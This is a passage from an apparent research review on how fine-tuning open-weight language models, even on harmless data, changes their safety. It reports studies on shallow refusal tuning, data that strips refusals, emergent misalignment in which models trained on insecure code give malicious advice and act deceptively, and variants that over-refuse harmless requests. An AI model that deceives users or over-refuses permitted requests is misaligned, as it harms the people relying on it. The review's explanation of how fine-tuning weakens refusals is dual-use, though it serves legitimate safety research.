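This guard-model result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuned variants. The behavioural test had only 20 harmful prompts, so a single reply changes the refusal rate by five percentage points, and the researchers scored replies by keyword. A guard model fine-tuned to answer general instructions is also learning a new task and may lose its old one completely, whereas an instruct model that writes a competent phishing email after fine-tuning has kept nearly all of its abilities and lost only the refusal. Another guard model in the study, WildGuard, went from 35% refusals to 5%, even though its internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts increased slightly. It apparently still represented the difference but no longer acted on it, so it had not forgotten in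 the usual sense.

Fraser and colleagues' experiment with training a model on its own answers is also relevant to forgetting. When they repeated it with Alpaca's questions, the compliance rate again rose far less than after training on the original answers. They point out that Dolly and Alpaca contain general questions of a kind the model could already handle. It had little new knowledge to acquire, so the harm presumably came from other differences between the original answers and its own, such as format, length or tone, which the experiment doesn't separate. There is also some doubt about which model they started from. The paper describes Llama-3.2-1B as instruction-tuned but links to the page of Meta's pretrained version, which would have had little safety tuning to lose, though this may just be a wrong link.

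Forgetting probably happens, but the term describes the outcome more than it explains it. A maker can't use it to predict which of two harmless datasets will reduce safety more.

### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning mainly changes the opening words of a reply, and that fine-tuning can therefore undo it by changing very little.

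"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also tests how much such openings matter in pretrained models. The pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the pretrained Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretrained models have already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

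They also compared instruct and pretrained models token by token. Given a harmful request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer $y$, they computed

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{instruct}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. $D_k$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Therefore, once a harmful answer is under way, the instruct model continues it much as the pretrained model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

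The developers' training methods make this outcome fairly natural. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model produces, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at stopping later. The problem persists in newer work. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard preference tuning caused some suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, so its effect isn't confined to the opening. A staged form of preference tuning suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly over the same range, averaged over three models.

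Llama-2-7B-Chat has learned to begin its replies to harmless requests with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the replies in many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. The model assigns those first tokens a low probability, so they produce a large loss and a large gradient. Qi and colleagues think the resulting large updates also change how the model begins its replies to harmful requests. The timing is consistent with this, since most of the increase in compliance with harmful requests came in the first ten steps. On Samsum, a set of conversations with summaries, the compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in those ten steps and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On SQL Create Context, where the task is to write database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

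To test the explanation, they changed the loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not move far from the parent's. They combined this with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. An appendix separates the two changes, and it is the most informative part of the paper for harmless data:

| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum | SQL Create Context | 100 harmful examples |
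|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Standard | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
| Standard with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| Constraint on first tokens | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Constraint with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

On harmful data, warm-up alone did not help and the constraint provided most of the benefit, which is good evidence for the first-words explanation. On the harmless datasets, warm-up alone worked nearly as well as the full method and did not reduce task performance. On Samsum, the constraint without warm-up hardly helped. These results suggest that oversized early steps cause much of the damage. The first tokens may well make those steps so large, but warm-up would help even if other tokens were responsible.

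Harmless training data barely changed Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's compliance rate, which further complicates the explanation. The rate was 1.8% before training and between 2.0% and 2.9% after standard fine-tuning on any of three harmless datasets. Gemma was trained at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, which could explain the difference between the two models.

Better support comes from a version of Llama-2 trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Its compliance rate was only 2.1% after standard fine-tuning on Samsum without warm-up.

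### Lists, arithmetic and other formats

Some harmless examples damage a model's safety much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove harmful requests and refusals from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then looked for the most damaging examples among those that remained.

One of their methods applies the gradient argument to single examples. They took ten harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one. For every candidate example $z$ they computed its gradient $g(z)$ over the first ten tokens of the answer, scaled to a standard length, and ranked the examples by

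$$\langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients for the harmful and the safe answers. A high score means that a step on $z$ should make the harmful answers more probable relative to the safe ones. The other method skips gradients and picks the examples whose internal representations in the model most resemble those of harmful examples.

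They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests. The original model complied with none of them. The results for Alpaca, averaged over five runs, were:

| 100 training examples | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest gradient scores | 3.8% |
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random arithmetic and unit conversions | 56.3% |
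| Openly harmful examples, for comparison | 65.8% |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5% |
| Most similar representations | 71.0% |

The selected examples were about as damaging as openly harmful ones, although a person reading them would find nothing wrong. On Dolly, the gradient method reached 53.3%, against 8.2% for 100 random examples, but its standard deviation across runs was 17.4 points. The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also worked on other models. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate was 57.0% after training on the Alpaca examples with the most similar representations and 25.9% after training on random ones. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

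Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic problems. When the answers to the same 100 questions were rewritten as lists without changing their content, the compliance rate more than quadrupled, which is the most convincing evidence that format itself matters. He and colleagues suggest that such data shifts the start of a reply from an apology to something like "1. The first step is", which would fit the first-words explanation well.

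Their results partly conflict with the simple gradient argument. The gradients of random Alpaca examples had a slightly negative cosine similarity with the harmful gradients, about −0.04. To first order, training on these examples should make harmful answers less probable, yet the compliance rate rose from 0% to 13.0%. Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful gradients also failed. On Dolly, training on the 100 highest-ranked examples led to a compliance rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the 100 lowest-ranked. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers corrected the ranking, but the researchers had no firm explanation for the original failure.

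The dataset alone evidently doesn't determine how much fine-tuning on mathematics affects safety. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful output was 41.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In the 2024 experiments of Qi and colleagues, the same model's rate was only 3.3% after three epochs on GSM8K. He and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high and much smaller batches, and the two teams also used different test requests and judges.

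### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on responses to coding requests that contained security vulnerabilities nobody had asked for. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved badly on prompts unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice or being deceptive. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment.

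The controls make it hard to attribute the result to code alone. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented with an educational purpose, such as showing students what a vulnerability looks like. The second control also contained insecure code, so the context of the answer must have mattered. The model plausibly learned something general about giving people harmful help without telling them, as well as how to write bad code.

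Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for this link in the gradients of two models that already showed emergent misalignment, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They collected clearly harmful replies from each model to questions that weren't about code, then checked whether the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples resembled those of the harmful replies more than the gradients of 6,000 matched secure examples did. When one insecure and one secure example were compared at random, the insecure one was more similar 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model; chance would give 50%. Because both models were already misaligned, the experiment shows a connection after the fact. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the misbehaviour from the parent model's gradients.

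Emergent misalignment only partly explains why harmless data can change safety. Insecure code can pass a filter that searches for abuse or weapons, but giving it to someone who asked for working code is harmful. Control experiments with secure code suggest that ordinary data does not produce this effect. Still, the research shows that a maker can't limit a safety check to the subject of the training data, because fine-tuning a model on code may also change how it answers medical or financial questions.

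### Scoring training examples in 2026

If particular examples cause much of the damage, a maker could look for them before training. Wang and colleagues propose a score for this. They build a danger direction by training the model on harmful answers, and a safety direction by applying preference tuning with safety data. Each direction is the difference between the weights after and before that training. For every candidate example $z$, they then calculate the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step would make to each weight matrix $m$, and compute

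$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

where the hats mean that each direction has length 1. Dividing by the size of the update matters because short answers otherwise get high scores regardless of their effect.

To check the score, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in a dataset, formed five groups of 1,000 from the highest to the lowest scores, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. The compliance rates for Qwen3-8B and Dolly show how their method compared with two others:

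| Ranking method | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| He and colleagues, gradients | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Reward model that reads the text | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the compliance rate fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 cases. With the gradient method of He and colleagues, it did so in one of six. They designed the method to find the worst 100 examples, not to rank a whole dataset, but on Qwen3-8B even its highest-ranked group was the least harmful of the five.

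The reward model in the last row was trained to rate the safety of text. It doesn't use gradients, and it didn't order the middle groups well. But the average gap between its highest and lowest groups was 43.8 percentage points, close to the new score's 49.9. Some of the risk in "harmless" data must therefore be detectable from the text alone, at least by a suitable model.

The scores also transferred between models. A ranking computed with Qwen3-8B still worked for the much larger Qwen3-32B, where compliance fell from 28.9% in the highest group to 2.0% in the lowest. However, the method depends on the weights used to calculate the updates. Wang and colleagues chose weights at which safety was especially sensitive, partly by saving versions of the model during a fine-tuning run. At less sensitive weights, the highest group's compliance rate was 38.4% instead of 71.3%, and compliance no longer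 fell steadily from the highest group to the lowest. This is another example of the small-step problem, because a gradient that is accurate at one point can predict the rest of the path poorly.

Reddy and colleagues designed SimpleLoRIF to work on large datasets. It computes and compresses gradients for only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public dataset for training instruct models, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that matched most closely.

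They then trained three small models on what was left and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Compared with training on the full dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 38% to 30% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 48% to 41% for Olmo-2-1B. Removing examples that a language model had judged unsafe by reading their text made almost no difference. The paper's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative to the starting rate. The largest drop was 10.7 percentage points, and most of the attacks that had worked before still worked. The test is also better evidence of how the models resist a deliberate attack than of how they respond to plain requests.

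The removed examples included more failed program runs, arithmetic word problems, and simple requests for code. Reddy and colleagues treat these patterns as only suggestive of the cause, but wonder whether very direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. Their filter removed just 7.9% of NuminaMath, one of the mathematical parts of Tulu 3, compared with an average of 20%, so this result doesn't support a general warning against training on mathematics.

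Reddy and colleagues also describe DataShield, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which uses the model's internal activations instead of gradients. It finds a direction in one layer's activations that separates compliant replies from refusals, then ranks training examples by how far they shift the model along that direction.

These methods rank examples within a dataset. None of them gives the compliance rate of the finished variant, which also depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. A maker can still use them to drop risky examples or to decide which of two datasets to try first.

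Someone who downloads the variant usually can't use these scores, because every score needs the text of the training examples and the downloader has only the weights and perhaps a model card. If the parent's weights are available too, the downloader can subtract them from the variant's and measure how far the weights moved in a danger direction. Wang and colleagues found that this distance increased as safety declined in all six combinations of model and dataset they tracked. But Qwen3-8B lost most of its safety only after most of the movement had happened, so the distance alone doesn't show how safe a variant is. Building the direction also requires a harmful dataset and a separate training run. Sending the variant a few hundred harmful requests is less work and measures its behaviour directly.

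## Wider comparisons of fine-tuned models with their parents

Someone who downloads a variant usually knows its parent and roughly what it was made for, and sometimes knows the tuning method. If these facts predicted how safety had changed, there would be no need to test each variant with hundreds of harmful requests. Four recent studies compare enough models to check whether they do. In the tables below, a change is the variant's score minus its parent's, so a negative safety change means the variant is less safe.

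### Four tuning methods on four parents

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained their own variants so they could vary one thing at a time. The parent models were Mistral-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, all instruct models with seven or eight billion parameters.

To find out which tuning methods people use, the researchers collected the records of about 835,000 models on Hugging Face and read the configuration files of 49,982 adapters. LoRA accounted for 96% of the adapters. The researchers tested it along with three much rarer methods that also freeze the original weights.

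IA³ rescales some of the vectors inside each layer. If $h$ is such a vector, the tuned model uses $\ell \odot h$, where $\ell$ is a trained vector of the same length and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Prompt-Tuning doesn't touch the layers. It trains a few "virtual tokens" that come before every input, so that the model reads

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_v,\; e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n)\,]$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the vector that normally represents the $i$-th token of the text, and $p_1, \dots, p_v$ are trained vectors that correspond to no actual word. P-Tuning also adds virtual tokens, but a small network generates them during training.

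The training data were about 20,800 examples each from UltraChat and UltraFeedback, two cleaned collections of ordinary conversations. The researchers combined each method with up to six settings, which varied in dataset, learning rate, number of epochs, and whether they used supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. They trained every combination three times, producing 264 models. They then removed ten that produced invalid output and 19 that had become much worse at conversation, leaving 235.

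The safety test used 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, from the benchmark that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for recognizing unsafe content, classified the answers, and the safety score is the percentage it labelled safe. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 93.9, Gemma 92.1, Qwen 83.9 and Mistral 55.2. Mistral's developer had released its model without specific safety tuning.

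Across all the fine-tuned models, the score fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But the average combines methods and parents that moved in different directions:

| Group, compared with the parents | Direction | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| IA³ | safer | 0.64 |
| LoRA | safer | 0.40 (p = 0.059) |
| Prompt-Tuning | less safe | 0.73 |
| P-Tuning | less safe | 0.72 |
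| Gemma, all methods | less safe | 1.04 |
| Llama, Qwen and Mistral, all methods | no significant change | not given |

These effect sizes measure how consistently scores moved in one direction across settings, not how many points they moved. The published values seem to follow the formula $z/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the test statistic and $n$ the number of settings compared. Gemma's value of 1.04 is the highest that 16 settings can produce, so apparently all 16 ended up less safe than the original.

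A smaller follow-up experiment measured the changes in points, averaged over the four parents. It used supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback for five epochs.

| Method | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-Tuning (20, 50, 100 virtual tokens) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-Tuning (20, 50, 100 virtual tokens) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

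IA³ raised the safety score by only about 1 point here, although its effect size in the main study was larger than LoRA's. LoRA moved the score further but less consistently.

The P-Tuning row weakens one of the main conclusions, that methods that add virtual tokens are less safe. Taraghi and colleagues write that settings such as the number of virtual tokens change the size of the effects but not this broad pattern. Yet P-Tuning's average loss of 15.3 points with 20 virtual tokens, the only number used in the main study, became a small gain with 50. Four parents are too few to confirm such a difference statistically or to establish that P-Tuning is unsafe in general.

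For community variants, the LoRA result matters far more than the overall average, which gives the four methods roughly equal weight even though Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning together made up only about 2% of the adapters on Hugging Face. LoRA made models safer on average, whereas harmless data had often reduced safety in earlier experiments. This is probably partly because of Mistral, whose safety often improved under LoRA and IA³. Its safety score started at 55, which left plenty of room to improve, while Llama could gain six points at most.

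A parent model's safety score did not predict how much fine-tuning would reduce it. Llama and Gemma started within two points of each other, but Llama's score barely changed while Gemma's declined consistently. The researchers mention earlier work suggesting that Gemma's safety depends on neurons in its first and last layers, which fine-tuning might disturb more easily, but they did not test this.

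The dataset, learning rate and number of epochs had no consistent effect. Supervised fine-tuning significantly lowered safety relative to the parent models (effect size 0.26), but preference optimization did not. This difference may partly reflect the choice of parents, because only the supervised runs included Gemma, on which the team couldn't get preference optimization to work.

### Categories and coding data

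An average over 11 categories can hide a serious loss of safety in one of them. Before fine-tuning, the four parents were safest on requests for child abuse content, with an average score of 98, and adult content was also among their safest categories, with 92. After fine-tuning, scores fell most steeply in these two categories and fraud. The score for privacy violations also fell significantly. Only the malware score rose significantly.

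The malware result is the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found in 2023, when malware was among the categories where fine-tuning reduced safety most. The parent models may explain the difference, since Mistral gave safe answers to only 13% of the malware requests before fine-tuning and had little room to get worse. Answers to fraud requests became less safe in both studies. With only 30 requests per category, a single answer changes a model's category score by 3.3 points, so these patterns are more reliable as averages over many variants than for any single variant.

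A variant can also keep refusing harmful requests but get worse in another way. Taraghi and colleagues asked the models questions about social groups where the correct answer was "unknown" because the accompanying text didn't give enough information. For example, a text might mention a boy and a girl, and the question would ask which of them is bad at maths. Llama's safety score was stable, but its accuracy on such questions fell by about 30 percentage points or more in a quarter of its settings.

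The team then trained another 96 variants on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions, to see whether the purpose of fine-tuning matters. These variants were significantly less safe than their parents, but their safety did not differ significantly from that of conversational variants trained with the same settings. Comparing them with the main study is harder because the researchers did not filter the coding variants for quality, since their quality test only covered conversation. The coding group could therefore include models as badly damaged as the 19 removed earlier, which would lower its score.

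### An audit of published variants

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested variants that other people had published, partly to have realistic cases for a repair method. They searched a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face for text models with one to two billion parameters and many derivatives. Four parents had 2,688 derivatives between them. A keyword search for terms related to fine-tuning and safety reduced these to about 1,300.

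A language model then checked whether each remaining model card documented the task, the method, the dataset, and any safety intentions or measures. About 80% of the cards documented the task, but only 28% documented the dataset and 11% anything about safety. The researchers picked a varied set by hand from the better documented models, including some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. They kept two families, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B as the parents, and later added variants of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

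Each model received scores from 0 to 100 on four axes, based on 15 public benchmarks:

- Safety is the share of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts that the model did not fulfil.
- Cyber is the same for requests to help with hacking and other cyber misuse.
- Acceptance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, so a low score means a lot of over-refusal.
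- General is accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Every benchmark has equal weight within its axis. The main results use about 40% of the 12,538 prompts, because the researchers reserved the rest to build their repair method. The table gives the changes from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Function calling means having a model operate other software.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General |
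|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's pretrained model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | conversation, with safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | function calling | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
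| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | function calling | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | instructions with reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Mean of all eight | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Mean without the pretrained model | | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |

The paper reports a mean safety loss of 4.9 points. This includes Meta's pretrained model, which isn't a fine-tuned version of the instruct model and never had that model's safety tuning. Without the pretrained model, the mean loss is 3.1 points for safety and close to zero for cyber misuse. Among the seven fine-tuned variants, safety changes range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

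Even 3.1 points may be too much, because two of the seven variants seem to have a different parent. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights were from those of the instruct model in one layer:

$$\delta = 100 \times \frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the instruct model's weight matrix, $W'$ is the other model's, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance was 18.3% for the pretrained model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, and between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five variants. The most likely explanation is that the makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct started from the pretrained model and changed its weights only slightly.

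If so, fine-tuning made both safer. Relative to the pretrained model, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 3.3 points on safety and code-instruct gained 14.4. The other five variants lost only 0.9 points on average compared with the instruct model, and improved by 5.6 points on cyber misuse. The same kind of mistake may account for one of the three large toxicity increases in the Oxford study.

### Other families and larger models

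The other three parents have four variants each:

| Parent | Variant | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Sushi-Coder | programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hh_harmful | trained on "harm data" | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DynaGuard | checking content | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-FC | function calling | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
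| Llama-3.1-8B | LeetCoder | programming | −13.3 | −14.9 | +9.2 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hh_harmful | trained on "harm data" | +3.3 | −22.4 | −19.8 | −31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | removing refusals | +3.8 | −6.1 | +4.4 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-Guard | checking content | +11.9 | +10.0 | −9.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Abliterated | removing refusals | −6.4 | −7.0 | −5.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | CodeForged | programming | −4.1 | +2.9 | −2.2 | −20.9 |
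| Qwen3.5-27B | Jailbreak | removing refusals | −0.3 | +3.0 | −7.5 | −10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | ReAligned | changing political answers | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.8 | −2.4 |

The small Qwen variants had no average safety loss, but only because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points, while the function-calling variant gained 18.5. The function-calling variant also answered harmless requests less often, by 29.7 points, so its safety gain apparently reflects a greater tendency to refuse any request. All four small Qwen variants refused more harmless requests than their parent did, by an average of 20.1 points.

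The changes also followed no simple pattern by model size. On average, the 8B variants gained 1.4 points on safety and lost 8.4 on cyber misuse, while the 27B variants lost 2.3 points on safety and were practically unchanged on cyber misuse. Four variants per parent are too few to attribute these differences to size.

Excluding the pretrained model, safety fell in 12 of the 19 variants and rose in seven, with a mean change of −1.2 points. General ability fell in all 19, so in this audit a variant's capabilities were much easier to predict than its safety. Strict answer formats may have contributed to the losses in ability, because a model that can answer a question may still fail to give the answer in the required form.

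There are good reasons to doubt the smaller differences. Three language models judged every answer, and the majority label counted. On answers from the fine-tuned models after the researchers applied their repair, all three judges agreed only 22% of the time. Most of the tests offer two labels, so judges choosing by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. Han and Takahashi also had another AI system relabel a sample as a check. It agreed with the majority on 79% of the answers to one set of harmful requests, but on only 53% for a set of cyber requests.

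Some of the scores also look implausible. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct supposedly refused nearly three quarters of the harmless requests while fulfilling 44% of the harmful ones. Its General score was 16.9, although guessing should give about 25 on the multiple-choice test that makes up half of the score. The "uncensored" 8B variant also scored as safer than its parent.

The researchers' instructions to the models could explain some of this. Before each conversation, they gave every model the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely. That makes the comparison fair, but someone who runs an uncensored variant at home is unlikely to include these instructions, and the variant might behave quite differently without them.

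### Medical models

If the purpose of fine-tuning determined how a model's safety changed, models tuned for the same field should change in the same direction. Medicine is a good test because several groups have made medical variants of the same few parent models.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), Nakao and Takemoto had models control a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model reads an instruction and a description of the room, including patients, a nurse and medical devices. It can refuse or return a plan built from 11 possible actions, such as moving or picking up an object. They used 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, for example to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and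 the violation rate is the share of responses it judged to be violations.

Seven of 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.451).

Whether a medical variant was safer than its parent depended mostly on who had made it. The UltraMedical models were safer than their parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM both include variants of Llama 3, so neither the parent family nor the medical purpose can explain why their results differed. The Aloe models had higher violation rates than their parents whether they were built on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5. This suggests that the cause was something in each group's data or training, though the study did not investigate what. Google's MedGemma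 was less safe than its parent at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

The Llama models in the study had an average violation rate of 80.7%, which left little room for fine-tuning to make many of the parents less safe in this setting. Nakao and Takemoto also suggest that requiring a robot controller to produce commands in a fixed format may itself weaken refusals. Medical fine-tuning could therefore change a model's safety by a different amount in ordinary chat.

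*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic picture, but from only two direct comparisons. It tested models in Japanese with three-turn conversations that move from an innocent question to a harmful medical request. A conversation might start with an academic question, turn into a piece of fiction, and end by asking for the harmful information. The test set had 2,345 conversations, based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and seven strategies for getting round refusals. Two language models rated each response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

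II-Medical, a medical model, exists in versions made from Qwen3 at two sizes:

| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The two raters often differed on single responses (a correlation of 0.64) but ranked the models almost identically (0.98 for the models' average scores), so the losses are unlikely to come from one rater's quirks. Liu and colleagues also found that the medical models' weaknesses persisted in English, so poor Japanese does not fully explain them.

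They suggest that medical fine-tuning may weaken safety in general, and the II-Medical results offer limited support for this. But both II-Medical versions belong to one model series, so they may share the same flaw. The UltraMedical result shows that medical variants can also become safer. The conversations are also deliberate attacks, and a model that complies after three adversarial turns might still refuse a plain request.

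### Using the parent, method and purpose to predict the change

Knowing a variant's parent helps most with predicting the variant's absolute safety. Across 45 open-weight models, including some medical variants, Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer models had lower violation rates. The rate was 10.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and 13.0 points lower for each standard deviation increase in release date. After they accounted for both, model family added practically nothing, although four families are too few to be sure.

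The parent is less useful for predicting how safety will change. Gemma is the best candidate for a family that reliably loses safety. All 16 settings in the controlled study made it less safe, and fine-tuning on Dolly raised the toxicity of both Gemma models in the Oxford study. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Gemma model on three harmless datasets in 2024, its compliance rate also rose each time, but by about one percentage point at most. Gemma's loss of safety therefore seems fairly consistent, though its size varies. For Qwen, even the direction of the change varies. Taraghi and colleagues found small safety gains on average, while II-Medical was less safe than Qwen3 at both sizes.

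Knowing that a maker used LoRA is very little help in predicting how a published variant's safety changed. LeetCoder and Nemotron-Guard are both LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, but their safety changes differ by 25 points. The controlled study's moderate gains from LoRA came from two clean conversational datasets and don't transfer to whatever data another maker used.

A variant's purpose predicts the change somewhat better at the extremes. The two variants built to check content for safety gained 0.5 and 11.9 points, and the four programming variants lost between 3.1 and 13.5. But code-instruct was probably compared with the wrong parent, and coding data was no worse than conversation data in the controlled study. The three function-calling variants ranged from −5.7 to +18.5. A maker's description of the safety measures wasn't much help in predicting the change either. Han and Takahashi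 found both small and large changes among models with safety notes and among models without them.

Comparing weights is not a good substitute for testing a model. Han and Takahashi estimated the direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and compared it with the parent's. On their 12 smaller models, including the pretrained one, the match was only weakly related to the overall loss across the four axes (rank correlation −0.23). Sushi-Coder had one of the largest safety losses, although its direction was almost identical to its parent's (cosine similarity 0.97). The function-calling Qwen variant had moved only 0.1% from its parent in the layer they measured, yet it had the largest safety gain and the largest increase in over-refusal.

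Each team's choice of models further limits these conclusions. Taraghi and colleagues removed the most damaged variants. This is reasonable if nobody would use them, but it could hide the worst safety losses. They also used only models of similar size, trained with a few common recipes. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented variants and deliberately included unusual ones, so their averages describe a varied set of examples rather than all published variants.

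The 14 medical pairs come from only six model series, and variants from the same series tend to change in similar ways, so the pairs provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated pairs would. None of the studies sampled variants at random or weighted them by use, so the share of variants that are less safe than their parents is still unknown, both among all uploads and among the models people run.

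## How much of the measured change is real

A variant can score differently from its parent even if its safety hasn't changed, because a test uses a limited set of prompts, a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, and judges make mistakes. Such errors could explain some of the differences in the studies so far, but others are too large.

### Sampling error in the Oxford counts

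Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave toxic output on 4.1% of the 2,400 prompts used by Hawkins and colleagues, and its Chinese-language variant on 5.5%. Because the team tested at temperature 0, there is little randomness in the answers. The main uncertainty is the choice of prompts, since another 2,400 of the same kind would have produced somewhat different rates. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

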